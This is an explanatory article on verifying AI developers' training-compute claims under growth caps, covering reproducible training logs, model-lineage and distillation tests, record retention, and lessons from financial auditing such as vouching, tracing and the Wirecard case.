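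The method calculates with more digits than the final weights need, then rounds after each layer of the model. The rounding removes most of the small differences between chips, but values near the halfway point can still round differently. If one chip gets 0.4999 and another gets 0.5001, the first rounds down to 0 and the second rounds up to 1. The developer therefore logs which way it rounded, except where its value was so close to the rounded one that copying the direction could mislead the auditor. The auditor copies the logged direction when needed.

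In tests on three types of Nvidia chip, this produced identical weights for an image classifier with 23 million parameters and a version of GPT-2 with 117 million. The two sides could then compare fingerprints instead of measuring distances. If the roots of their Merkle trees differ, they work down the tree to the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then repeat only the disputed stretch, without trusting either side about the rest.

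The prototype increased training time by a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor. It also needed a lot of storage. The rounding log for GPT-2 took up about 18 MB for each step of 512 tokens, even after compression. At the same rate per token, a run of 50 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 million TB, and a larger model would need more per token. The auditor used fewer than one in ten million of the logged decisions, so there may be room to shrink the log. Every frontier model requires training across many machines at once, which Srivastava and colleagues left to future work.

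An auditor with the same type of chip as the developer has an easier task, and recent software has made it easier still. In 2021, Jia and colleagues found that settings meant to make results repeatable slowed training considerably and helped with only one of their two classifiers. By August 2026, the AI companies DeepSeek and Thinking Machines were reportedly using repeatable software for production training. DeepSeek described the loss of performance as minimal, and Thinking Machines put it at 5%. If other developers can match this, re-running segments on the same chips could become routine.

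Repeatable software would also help an auditor check inference, which uses a large share of many developers' chips and could conceal training. To reproduce a model's answer, the auditor needs the fixed weights, a few megabytes of text at most, and little compute. But reproducing a step partway through a training run also requires terabytes of saved state. In 2026, researchers therefore proposed accepting work as inference only if a verifier can reproduce it from fixed weights and a small input.

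### Keeping the data secret

Anyone who re-runs a segment needs the developer's data, weights and code. Shavit proposes doing this on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, with only the verdict leaving the cluster. Scher and Thiergart call shared infrastructure of this kind "a tall order" between rival countries.

It should be easier within one country, where a regulator could run the cluster under its own laws and restrict the outgoing connection. At 1,000 bits a second, copying out a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 250 years, but a one-page description of a new training method would take less than a minute. A slow connection therefore protects the weights much better than it protects ideas.

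Zero-knowledge proofs could remove the need for trust, because they let a developer prove that a computation on committed data gave a committed result without revealing the data or the result. However, the proofs can take a long time to produce. In a comparison by Srivastava and colleagues, a 2024 proof system for training took 22 minutes to prove one step for an image model with 10 million parameters and a batch of 16 images, while their own method took six seconds for the same kind of task. At 22 minutes a step, a run of 100,000 steps would take more than four years to prove, even for a model that small.

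A developer could prove only a random sample of its computations, which might already be practical for inference. In an informal 2026 experiment with very small models, proving that one token came from a committed model took over a million times as long as producing it. At that rate, a developer that set aside 0.1% of its compute could prove about one token in a billion, so it would likely be caught if it falsified many billions of tokens. For long texts, each proof could take several thousand times as much compute if it had to cover all the earlier tokens.

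Sampling helps much less with training, because a training step is a far larger unit than a token. A run of 50 trillion tokens in batches of 50 million has a million steps. If a proof takes a million times as much compute as the work it covers, proving one step would take as much compute as the entire run. Developers would need to prove small pieces of a step instead, or proofs would have to take much less compute. Programming errors have also allowed some proof systems to accept false statements, so the proof software would need its own audit. Re-running segments on a trusted cluster looks like the better option for now.

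### Re-checking a run after three years

Fingerprints last indefinitely and take up almost no space, but the auditor can't do much with them if the files they were computed from are gone. To repeat part of an old run, the auditor needs everything in the table below. The sizes are rough estimates for a model with a trillion parameters and 50 trillion training tokens.

| What the auditor needs | Approximate size | What may happen to it within three years |
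|---|---|---|
| Training data, in order | 200 TB | The developer deletes some of it when a licence ends or a person asks for removal |
| Code, settings and software libraries | Small | The old libraries stop working on new machines |
| Training state at the start of each segment | 14 TB each | The developer deletes it to save money |
| Comparable chips | At least 175 H100s, just to hold the training state | The developer sells or scraps them |

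The training state is larger than the finished model because it includes the running averages that the training software uses to decide how much to change each weight. A common arrangement stores a 2-byte weight, a more precise 4-byte copy and two 4-byte averages, or 14 bytes per parameter. That is 14 TB for a trillion parameters, and other number formats give totals between about 10 and 20 TB. This is consistent with Shavit's estimate that each checkpoint may require terabytes.

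Saving a checkpoint every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints of 14 TB each, or about 30,000 TB. At $5 per terabyte a month, storing them for three years would cost about $5.4 million. The chips for such a run would cost roughly $210 million at $2 per chip-hour, so storage would add less than 3%. Both prices are assumptions, but if they are roughly right, a leading developer could probably afford to keep every checkpoint. The burden could be heavier for a smaller company that trains many experimental models.

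A developer could store less by keeping only the weights, which take up about 2 TB per checkpoint, and deleting the rest of the training state. The auditor could still check whether the training took place by using the memorisation test, which needs only the weights and takes little compute. That test is also less sensitive to the type of chip, because it only measures how well the model predicts text.

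An auditor could randomly draw 50 segments to re-run after the developer has deposited all its fingerprints. The developer would then keep the full training state at the start of each of those segments and the weights at the end, about 800 TB in total, along with the data for those segments. The draw must come after the deposits because a developer that already knew which segments would be chosen could falsify the others. However, an auditor who later became suspicious of a different segment could no longer re-run it.

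Old chips are harder to replace than storage. An auditor could keep a small cluster of each generation, but a developer may train on chips that nobody else can buy. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could then rerun a segment of the training on its own cluster and save checkpoints at much shorter intervals. The verifier would apply the same tests to these shorter segments. It could repeat the process until the remaining work was small enough to check independently, but this helps only while the developer still has the chips.

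The best way to deal with ageing evidence is to re-run the segments within a few months of training and record the verdict in the same append-only log. In Jia and colleagues' scheme, the verifier keeps a list of records it has approved, so it can check a parent model by looking it up. Next year's auditor could likewise rely on this year's verdict on a baseline unless new evidence cast doubt on it. The developer would still have to keep the inputs, in case a regulator changed how it counts compute.

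Locking training records doesn't help with models that nobody audited at the time. A developer might start a 2027 model from open weights that another company released in 2024 without a training transcript or deposited fingerprints. A fingerprint made in 2027 would prove only that the file existed by then, and the weights might be the only evidence left of where the model came from.

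## Testing claimed parentage from the weights

When a model has no training records, its weights may still show which model it came from. Two training runs that start from different random weights almost never end with similar weights, even if the design and the data are the same. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only a little, so the child's weights stay measurably close to the parent's.

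The simplest measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If a and b are the weights of two models, listed in the same order, it is

(a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Identical models get 1 and unrelated ones get about 0. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, compared a heavily compressed copy of the open model Mistral 7B with the original and got 0.998. Against an unrelated model of the same shape, the copy got 0.003. Cryptographic fingerprints can't show this kind of partial resemblance.

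### Turning closeness into a test

A developer can defeat plain cosine similarity without retraining the model. Each layer contains hidden units whose order doesn't matter, so shuffling them rearranges the weights but doesn't change the model's answers. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) did this to fine-tuned versions of four public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and cosine similarity with the parent fell by more than 0.93 each time.

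Their own test is immune to shuffling. It applies to residual networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it. Most current language models are built this way. The test has four steps:

1. In each block, multiply the matrix that leads into the hidden units by the one that leads out of them: M = W_out × W_in. Shuffling the units changes both matrices, but the changes cancel in the product.
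2. Remove the part that trained models have in common: R = M − (tr(M) ÷ d) × I. Here tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows and I is the identity matrix. Training produces a strong diagonal in unrelated models too, so it is no evidence of ancestry.
3. Match the blocks of the two models and average the cosine similarity of their R matrices. This average is the score.
4. Score the reference model against independently trained models of the same shape. The suspect counts as related only if it scores higher than all of them.

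With n independent models for comparison, an unrelated suspect model has at most a 1 ÷ (n + 1) chance of ranking above all of them. Seven models can only guarantee a false-positive rate of at most 12.5%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 99 models. Few designs have that many independently trained models. A frontier developer's private design may have none, and training one for comparison could cost as much as training the audited model.

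However, the guarantee doesn't account for how far apart the scores are, and in practice the gap is large. Thakur and Khoury compared Meta's LLaMA-2 7B with three documented descendants and seven independent models of the same shape. Two descendants scored above 0.99. The third, CodeLlama, scored 0.336 after much more additional training. None of the independent models scored above 0.0004.

They also ran controlled tests on 52 pairs of small residual networks and 45 pairs of GPT-2-style language models with about 30 million parameters. The AUROC was 1.0 on both sets (0.5 would be chance), so every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. Plain cosine similarity did equally well except when the weights had been tampered with, so the new test's advantage is its resistance to attempts to disguise parentage.

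That resistance has limits. When Thakur and Khoury deliberately altered small networks to lower the score, the networks lost only 1.5% of their performance in reaching the threshold and 12% in getting reliably below it. A developer might accept a 1.5% loss to hide a parent whose compute counts toward the developer's cap.

### Searching for an unknown parent

An auditor often won't have a particular parent model to test. More than 60% of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, document no parent, according to a count that Bin Adil and Aamir cite. Nobody has checked the parents listed for the rest.

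The tool modelDNA compares a suspect model with a database of well-known base models. It samples the same positions in every model, reading only 100 to 300 MB of the 15 GB in a 7-billion-parameter model. It combines the samples' cosine similarity with other measures, such as how widely the weights vary from layer to layer, to estimate the probability of a match. It reports a match at 90% or more and an inconclusive result between 50% and 90%.

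Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 models whose makers had documented the parent, with eight candidate bases. They computed scores for 13 of the 15, and the tool picked the right parent for all 13. It reported no match for any of 107 wrong pairings, the highest of which scored 66%. The sample is small enough that a tool that found only 80% of parents would still get 13 out of 13 about once in 18 attempts.

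They left out the other two because they expected the tool to abstain. One was a copy compressed in a format that the tool can't unpack. The other, SOLAR-10.7B, had grown from 32 layers to 48, and the tool found no match because it can't line up models with different numbers of layers. A developer could presumably hide a model's parent by changing the number of layers.

The same samples can identify the ingredients of a merged model. If y is the merged model's sample and x₀, x₁ and so on are the candidates' samples, then y is roughly a weighted average of them. The candidates usually descend from one base and are nearly identical, so ordinary regression can't separate them. Because the shares must add up to 1, however, one candidate can be subtracted from everything:

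y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀) + …

Only the changes made by fine-tuning remain, and these usually point in different directions. For Monarch-7B, the method recovered parent shares of 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, where the model's maker had published 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The method fails if a true parent is missing from the list. A limit that counts every ancestor once wouldn't need the shares, but the auditor would still need the complete list of parents.

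### Which model came first

Thakur and Khoury's score is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of two models is the parent. This matters because a developer could raise its baseline by claiming that last year's model descended from a larger one, when the larger model was actually made later.

MoTHer, a 2025 method by Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, reconstructs a whole family tree of models. It links models whose weights are close and infers the direction of each link from kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues tested it on 176 open language models in 16 families. The kurtosis rule got 74.4% of parent–child directions right, and the full method identified the original base model in only three families.

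Li and colleagues do better by adding a third model from the same family, the witness. Suppose fine-tuning moves a parent's weights by u to make one child and by v to make another. From the parent, the children lie in directions u and v, which are nearly at right angles because unrelated changes to billions of weights rarely line up. From the first child, the parent lies in direction −u and the other child in direction v − u. Both directions contain −u, so the angle between them is smaller.

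If u and v are equally long and perpendicular, the cosine is 0 from the parent and about 0.71 from the child. The measured averages were 0.02 and 0.55. Choosing the model with the lower value as the parent was right 95.3% of the time with one witness and 99.4% with every available witness. With one witness, nearly half of the errors came from a single family of very small models. However, the answers used for scoring came from Hugging Face's listings, the same self-reports that an auditor would want to check.

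The method is weaker at telling a parent from a sibling, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on parents and its accuracy on siblings) of 82.4%. Mistaking a sibling for a parent would change a model's compute total. In the earlier example, B and C are both children of A, and B's total is 6 × 10^25 FLOP. An auditor who mistook C for B's parent would calculate B's total as 8 × 10^25 FLOP.

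Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, use both weights and behaviour to test parentage. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's and add the difference to the weights the parent started from to make an artificial third model. They then put the same questions to all three models and use a trained network to assess whether the child's and the artificial model's answers together account for the parent's. For models derived from Llama-3.1-8B, the test detected 97% of true relationships and wrongly accepted 2% of false ones. For the Qwen2.5-1.5B family, the figures were 99% and 1%.

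Even at a false-match rate of 2%, an auditor who checked one new model against 100 unrelated ones would get at least one false match about 87% of the time, if the errors were independent. A match should therefore lead to a request for records rather than straight to a penalty.

### When only the outputs are available

A company may refuse to hand over its weights but still let an auditor query the model. The auditor can then compare its outputs with another model's. Li and colleagues ran an earlier test of this kind on their own collection of models. It found 146 of 160 true descendants and wrongly flagged one of 2,400 unrelated pairs. The test can show that two models are related, but not which came first.

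Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, recover the direction from the probabilities a model assigns to given texts. Fine-tuning on a task makes its training examples more probable, and later descendants inherit some of that increase. For a possible parent f and child m, they measure how much more probable m finds the examples from each task. If f really is the parent, one task should show a large rise and the rest almost no change. A grandparent would show two or more rises, and a descendant would show a fall. They score each pair as

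largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

and choose the tree with the highest total score.

Researchers built 25 family trees of seven or nine models each, starting from base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Using the models' actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time. With similar examples that the models hadn't trained on, accuracy fell to 55.8%, compared with about 17% for random guessing in the seven-model trees. A simple comparison of weights found every parent-child link in every tree, but not which model was the parent. An auditor should therefore ask for the weights whenever possible.

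The output method also assumes that the auditor has every model in the tree and knows every task used in training. A complete ledger would provide that information, but it would also make the test much less necessary.

### What parentage leaves out

None of these tests measures compute. A lower similarity score does not reliably mean more training since the parent. CodeLlama fits that pattern, but Thakur and Khoury's results for the small GPT-2-style models contradict it.

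| How the suspect was made | Average score against the reference model |
|---|---|
| Storing the weights with fewer digits | 0.999 |
| Training a small add-on and merging it in | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuning for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Deleting 30% to 70% of the weights | 0.937 |
| Distillation into a new model | 0.002 |
| Independent training | 0.003 |

Deleting weights takes almost no compute, yet it lowered the score more than fine-tuning did. An auditor can use a weight test to identify whose ledger entries to look up, but if the parent's developer kept none, the parent's compute remains unknown.

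Most of the tests also need both models' weights. The language models in these studies were open, and most had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Applying the tests to closed frontier models would require each company to give an auditor access. A regulator could reduce the security risk by keeping samples of the weights (about 1.5 MB each for modelDNA) instead of full copies. It would have to choose the sampled positions itself and keep them secret, because a developer who knew them could alter just those weights.

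The last two rows of the table matter most for a limit that counts teachers. Thakur and Khoury class a distilled student as unrelated to its teacher because it inherits no weights, and their test separates the two as intended. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no weight-based method can link a distilled student to its teacher. Model E, the distilled model in the earlier example, would appear to have no parent, and its total would be 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of the 1.02 × 10^26 the broadest rule assigns.

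### Detecting distillation from behaviour

A student model does inherit habits from its teacher. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, look for them by comparing the student with an earlier model from the same line. For each candidate teacher, they calculate

score = earlier model's prediction error − student's prediction error

on text that the teacher wrote. The true teacher should have the highest score, since training on its outputs makes its style easier to predict.

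The students in the experiment were small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, trained on the outputs of three teachers. The test covered only the 19 students that distillation had improved, and the method identified the right teacher from four candidates for all of them. Without the earlier model as a reference, the same measure failed for every student of two of the teachers, because some text is easy for any model to predict. The checkpoints in a ledger would give an auditor that reference model.

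Choosing among four candidates is easier than deciding whether distillation took place at all. The method also assumes that a model had one teacher and was distilled in the final stage of training, but a commercial model may have learned from several teachers at different stages.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, test whether a suspect model was distilled from a given teacher while controlling the rate of false accusations. They fine-tuned 50 models on the teacher's written reasoning and 50 on ordinary reference answers, then checked which group the suspect resembled. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students, the test identified every distilled model at a false-positive rate of about 2%. A single question gave weak evidence, with an AUROC of about 0.67, but 500 questions together separated the groups completely. Suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning were harder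 to distinguish, but the test still flagged them at a looser 5% level.

The false-positive rate can't go below 1 ÷ (number of independent models + 1), so a rate of 0.1% would require 999 independent models, which would be expensive for a frontier model. The auditor also has to know some of the questions the student trained on. If the teacher belongs to another company, that company's query logs may contain them, and the developer under audit can't edit those logs. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a way to identify such questions from the student, but the method's AUROC on one dataset was 0.855, so it would also pick out many questions the student didn't train on.

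A teacher model's owner could make detection easier by watermarking the model's outputs, which means slightly favouring certain words in a secret pattern. *Watermark Basins* (2026) presents a detector that needs only text from the suspect model. Further training on clean data can weaken the signal, and the method doesn't work if the teacher's outputs weren't watermarked.

Shang and colleagues also tried their lineage test on distilled models, using small image classifiers. They first distilled the suspect back into a network with the original's design so that they could compare the weights. Detection fell from 99% to 76% for the best student and 36% for the worst. Even the best student was only 65% accurate, compared with 90% for the original, so the experiment gives little evidence of how well the test would work on the high-quality students a developer would want.

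Nobody appears to have measured the error rates of these distillation tests on a current frontier model. Rawat and colleagues came closest, applying their method to Alibaba's QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. They report evidence of possible distillation. For example, DeepSeek-R1 was the best match for QwQ's teacher. Outsiders cannot confirm such findings or count the method's errors without the developers' training records.

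More accurate tests wouldn't help an auditor enforce a growth limit when the teacher model is unavailable. Rawat's method can identify only teachers whose outputs the auditor can obtain, and Chen and Du's requires a specific teacher to test. A developer could distill a large internal model that it never released, then delete that model. The auditor would have no candidate to test, and the best remaining evidence of the teacher would be the chip-hours used to train and run it.

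## What financial audit trails teach

Financial auditors check for invented and missing entries by following the documents that link the accounts to the events behind them. *AS 1105*, the evidence standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for audits of US listed companies, lists occurrence (the recorded events happened) and completeness (nothing that should be recorded is missing) among the claims a company makes when it presents its accounts.

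### Vouching and tracing

An auditor tests whether recorded sales occurred by vouching, which means picking entries from the sales ledger and looking for the invoice, dispatch note and customer order behind each one. The auditor tests whether the ledger is complete by tracing, which means picking customer orders and following them forward to the ledger. ACCA, an international accountancy body, teaches its students that the direction of the test determines what it shows. An auditor who starts from orders will miss invented sales, because they have no orders behind them, and one who starts from the ledger will miss omitted sales, because they aren't in it.

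Likewise, if a developer records 40 genuine training runs and leaves out one, an auditor can vouch all 40 entries correctly and still miss the violation.

| Test | Where the auditor starts | What the auditor looks for | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching | A run in the compute ledger | Its job log, checkpoints and cloud invoice | An invented or inflated run |
| Tracing | A job log, cloud invoice, stored checkpoint or released model | The matching ledger entry | An omitted or understated run |

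Tracing works only if the starting documents are nearly complete. The US Government Accountability Office's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) tells auditors of federal agencies to select items from an independent source that is likely to be complete, such as a shipping log. ACCA's *Audit Monitoring Review* reports a common deficiency in which auditors took sales samples from ledger reports instead of original documents such as sales orders or till rolls. In a compute audit, the equivalent mistake would be to trace jobs from a list supplied by the developer's compliance team. The auditor should take the list from the software that assigned the chips, or from the people who run the data center.

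Auditors also test cut-off, which is whether each transaction is recorded in the right period. Cut-off matters more under a growth limit than in ordinary accounts, because moving compute from this year to last year lowers this year's total and raises the total it is compared with. Suppose a developer's yearly compute rises from 1.00 × 10^27 to 1.65 × 10^27 FLOP, which breaks a growth limit of 1.58. If the developer redates less than 2% of this year's work (0.03 × 10^27 FLOP) to the previous December, the totals become 1.03 × 10^27 and 1.62 × 10^27, and the growth factor falls to 1.57. An auditor should therefore vouch the last entries of the old year and trace the first jobs of the new one, however small.

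### Opening balances

A company's accounts for one year start from the balances at the end of the year before. A newly appointed auditor has to rely on those balances without having seen how the company arrived at them. International Standard on Auditing 510 covers this situation, whether another firm audited the earlier year or nobody did. Under the Irish edition, IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 510* (2026), the new auditor must:

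1. Read the latest accounts and the previous auditor's report, if they exist.
2. Check that the company carried last year's closing balances forward correctly, or restated them where necessary.
3. Check that the opening balances follow appropriate accounting policies, and that the company has applied the same policies this year or properly explained the change.
4. Get evidence about the balances themselves from the previous auditor's working papers, from this year's audit work, or from procedures designed for the purpose.

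How much an auditor can learn about last year's balances from this year's work depends on the item. If a customer pays an old bill in February, the payment is evidence that the debt existed in December. Stock is harder, because a count at the end of this year is little evidence of how much there was at the start. The auditor may have to count the stock now and reconcile the count to the opening quantity. For long-term debt, the auditor can ask the lender for the opening balance.

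An auditor can fairly easily work back to a developer's earlier chip count in this way. If the developer has 130,000 chips today, received 40,000 during the year and scrapped 10,000, it began the year with 100,000. At 40% utilisation, that many H100s could have performed at most about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in the preceding year, so the auditor could reject a claimed yearly total of 1.5 × 10^27. The chip count would not help the auditor check a claim that the largest single run took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, because the cluster could have done that run and much other work.

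Inherited compute is the closest match to an opening balance. A parent model's total carries forward into its descendant, and the parent's weights may still be available as evidence, much as a customer's later payment is evidence of an old debt. The previous maximum in a ratio rule is a completed flow, closer to last year's revenue than to last year's bank balance, and may leave nothing on the premises to check it against. The rule also multiplies any error in that maximum. Overstating opening stock by €1 million typically reduces this year's profit before tax by €1 million, but at a growth factor of 1.58, each extra unit in the previous maximum adds 1.58 units to the cap.

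Access to the previous auditor's papers varies by country. The Irish edition notes that an outgoing statutory auditor must give its successor all relevant information about the company. In India, according to *Significance of Auditing Opening Balances*, rules of professional conduct forbid outgoing auditors to share their working papers, so the new auditor must reconstruct last year's closing position from the client's records and signed accounts. In compute audits, the Indian rule would deny the new auditor the best evidence available, which is the previous auditor's notes on segments they re-ran while the chips and data still existed. A growth-rate rule should make the handover compulsory. The new auditor would still have to judge how competent and independent the previous one was, as IAASA requires.

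### When the evidence is missing

An auditor who can't get enough evidence about opening balances must either qualify the opinion, which means approving the accounts except for the doubtful item, or disclaim it, which means giving no opinion. If the auditor finds that the balances are materially wrong and the company hasn't dealt with the error properly, the auditor must give either a qualified opinion or an adverse one, which rejects the accounts.

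The standard also lets an auditor give different opinions on different parts of the accounts, unless local law forbids it. In its worked example, a company appoints its auditor on 30 June, too late to watch the stock count at the start of the year. The auditor can confirm the company's financial position on 31 December. But opening stock affects the year's profit, so the auditor qualifies the opinion on profit and cash flow.

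A developer's first ledger year would often end the same way. If the ledger started on 1 January 2027, an auditor could give an opinion at the end of that year on the compute used in 2027 but, without good records for 2026, not on growth since 2026. Growth from 2027 to 2028 would then be the first growth figure based on two audited years.

Investors can respond to a qualified audit opinion by paying less for the shares, but a regulator has to decide whether a training run may go ahead. The rule therefore needs a default for a baseline that nobody can verify. The regulator could count only the compute that the evidence supports. If a developer claims 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for its largest earlier run and the surviving records support 0.9 × 10^26, its cap would be 1.42 × 10^26 instead of 2.37 × 10^26. Developers would then gain nothing from undocumented claims, but an honest developer that deleted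 its logs before anyone told it to keep them would also get a lower cap.

A fixed ceiling in the first year, with growth limits only from the second, would be fairer to such developers. But everyone would then know in advance which year sets the baseline, and could inflate it with real but pointless training. Accepting only documented compute from a year that is already over avoids this. That seems the better default for leading developers, which probably have at least billing records.

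A new developer's cap is the rule's floor, so it doesn't have to prove how much compute it used earlier, but the auditor should verify that it is new. An existing developer could set up a subsidiary with its own floor, and departing employees could start a company with a checkpoint they took with them. The auditor should ask who owns and finances the company, where its chips came from, and whether its first model started from random weights. If the company has taken over another developer's models or business, it should also take over that developer's ledger.

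### Rules for keeping the records

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or themselves, to keep ledgers and daily trading records for six years and many other records, such as business correspondence, for three. They must keep all of these records in an easily accessible place for the first two years.

According to the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, from 1997 broker-dealers that kept required records electronically had to use storage that can be written once and never altered. The SEC adopted an alternative on 12 October 2022, with a compliance date of 3 May 2023. Firms may now use an ordinary system if it keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) requires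 the trail to include every change and deletion, the date and time, the identity of the person responsible where applicable, and anything else needed to recreate the original record.

Either option would preserve a compute ledger's original record even if somebody tried to change it, which fingerprints can't do. A developer should still deposit fingerprints with an outsider, because a firm that controls the whole system might be able to falsify its own audit trail.

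The audit trail covers only the final records that the rules require, not drafts. It applies to a firm's daily record of trades, for example, but not to each version of the information during the day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). This limit would matter for compute because a training run can last three months, and a developer might call its running total a draft until the end. A compute rule would have to make entries final at short intervals, perhaps daily.

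Retention rules also have to cover auditors. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, destroyed large numbers of Enron documents in autumn 2001 as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstruction in June 2002. The firm had almost ceased to exist by the time the Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005 because the trial judge had not clearly told jurors that they had to find conscious wrongdoing.

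Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 802 sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison for destroying, altering or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that hasn't started yet. It also requires auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers for five years, with up to ten years in prison for a wilful violation. SEC rules extended the period to seven years.

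A seven-year retention period would be ample for a rule that looks back only one year. It might be too short for inherited compute, because a model can have an ancestor more than seven years old. It would be safer to start the period from the last time anyone used the model as a parent or a baseline. The penalty for destroying records should also be at least as large as the penalty for exceeding the cap. Otherwise, a developer that has exceeded the cap would do better to delete its logs and accept the smaller penalty.

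### Correcting a figure without erasing it

When a company discovers a material error in earlier accounts, US and international accounting rules require it to restate the affected years and disclose the size of the correction. Companies commonly show the old figure, the adjustment and the new figure side by side, and the original report of a US listed company stays in the SEC's public files. A compute ledger could use the same layout if, for example, a developer found in 2028 that it had assumed too high a utilisation for its largest run of 2026.

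| | As first reported | Correction | As restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest run of 2026 (FLOP) | 1.50 × 10^26 | −0.12 × 10^26 | 1.38 × 10^26 |
| Cap for 2027 (FLOP) | 2.37 × 10^26 | −0.19 × 10^26 | 2.18 × 10^26 |

Suppose the developer trained a model with 2.30 × 10^26 FLOP in 2027. The training run complied with the cap as everyone understood it then but exceeded the restated cap. A later auditor would need both the original and restated figures to see what the developer relied on and investigate whether the first figure was an honest mistake. The new figures alone would show an unexplained violation. Corrections that raise a baseline deserve more suspicion than this one, especially if they come just after a cap has become inconvenient.

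### Wirecard and direct confirmation

The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after its auditor, EY, refused to approve its 2019 accounts. EY could not find enough evidence for €1.9 billion of recorded cash, about a quarter of the balance sheet, according to South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. The money was supposedly in trust accounts at two Asian banks, but both denied any business relationship with Wirecard (Fortune, 2020). Wirecard soon admitted that the balances probably did not exist.

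EY had audited Wirecard for close to a decade. Fortune (2020), citing the Financial Times, reported that between 2016 and 2018 EY relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and an outside trustee. Critics fault EY for not requesting documents directly from OCBC, the Singapore bank said to hold the accounts. EY has responded by citing Singapore's bank secrecy laws.

The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023) reports that in March 2016 a director of the trustee firm nearly revealed the truth because people in Singapore, Dubai and Munich had failed to coordinate. Wirecard's managers hurried to explain his statement, and he then confirmed to EY that he did hold the cash. EY therefore had confirmation from an outsider, but not from the bank where the money was supposed to be. By 2020 EY was describing what it had received as "spurious balance confirmations",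 according to *Crisis deepens at Wirecard as auditor says $2.1 billion missing* (2020).

In September 2026 the presiding judge in the Wirecard trial in Munich said there was no indication that the Asian business behind much of the company's reported revenue had existed, as finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026) reports. Markus Braun, the former chief executive, maintains that the business was real and that others stole the proceeds without his knowledge. The verdict on him and two co-defendants is due on 14 January 2027, according to Heute's *Vor Wirecard-Urteil* (2026).

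A confirmation request can also go to the wrong place. In the fraud at the Italian company Parmalat, which collapsed in 2003, the auditors tried to check an account by sending a request to an address Parmalat had given them. The address belonged to one of the company's own lawyers.

The PCAOB standard ranks evidence in a way that fits both cases. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. When a company provides an electronic document that it says came from outside, the auditor should find out how the company received and stored it and test whether anyone modified it, or test the company's controls over such documents. A cloud invoice forwarded by a developer is indirect evidence, so the auditor should get the billed figure from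 the cloud provider, using contact details that the developer didn't supply.

### Who could confirm compute

Three kinds of company could play the part that OCBC should have played.

| Third party | What it can confirm | What it can't confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Chips rented, their type, and the hours billed | What the developer trained |
| Chip seller | Number and type of chips, delivery dates, serial numbers | Whether the buyer used, resold or scrapped them |
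| Electricity supplier | Energy delivered to a site in each billing period | Which chips used it, and for what |

Asking a provider to confirm the hours in a developer's ledger tests occurrence. To test completeness, the auditor has to ask an open question, such as how many chips the seller delivered to the developer and its affiliates in total, and has to ask sellers and providers that the developer never mentioned. The auditor also can't assume that these firms are independent, because some large cloud providers have invested billions in the AI developers that rent their chips and so have a stake in the answer.

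Old electricity bills could be particularly useful for checking a baseline, because they outlast the cluster. Suppose a developer claims that last year's largest run used 48,800 chips for 90 days. If each working chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, the run should have used about 148 gigawatt-hours. If it lasted only 70 days, it used about 115, and the site's bill should show up to 33 gigawatt-hours less. The bill might hardly differ, though, if the chips served customers for the other 20 days.

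When a recorded amount doesn't match such an estimate, GAO wants the difference explained in numbers. In its example, an auditor expects interest costs of $80 million and finds $95 million in the accounts. Management has to show that a rate one percentage point higher added $10 million and that extra borrowing added $4.5 million, and the auditor has to check both against the lenders' statements. Saying only that the agency borrowed more and that rates went up would explain the direction of the difference but not its size. Likewise, a developer that attributes a gap of 33 gigawatt-hours to "better cooling" should have to show how much of the gap the cooling explains, and the auditor should check that figure against independent records.

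### A run without a counterparty

The comparison with financial audits fails for the training run itself, because when a developer trains a model on its own chips, no second party records the run. When one company pays another, both record the payment, and they usually have reasons to disagree about it. A seller that inflates its sales therefore needs customers who will say they bought the goods. The companies that sold a developer its chips and power can't confirm its training records in the same way, because they don't know whether a given chip was used in March for training or for answering users' questions.

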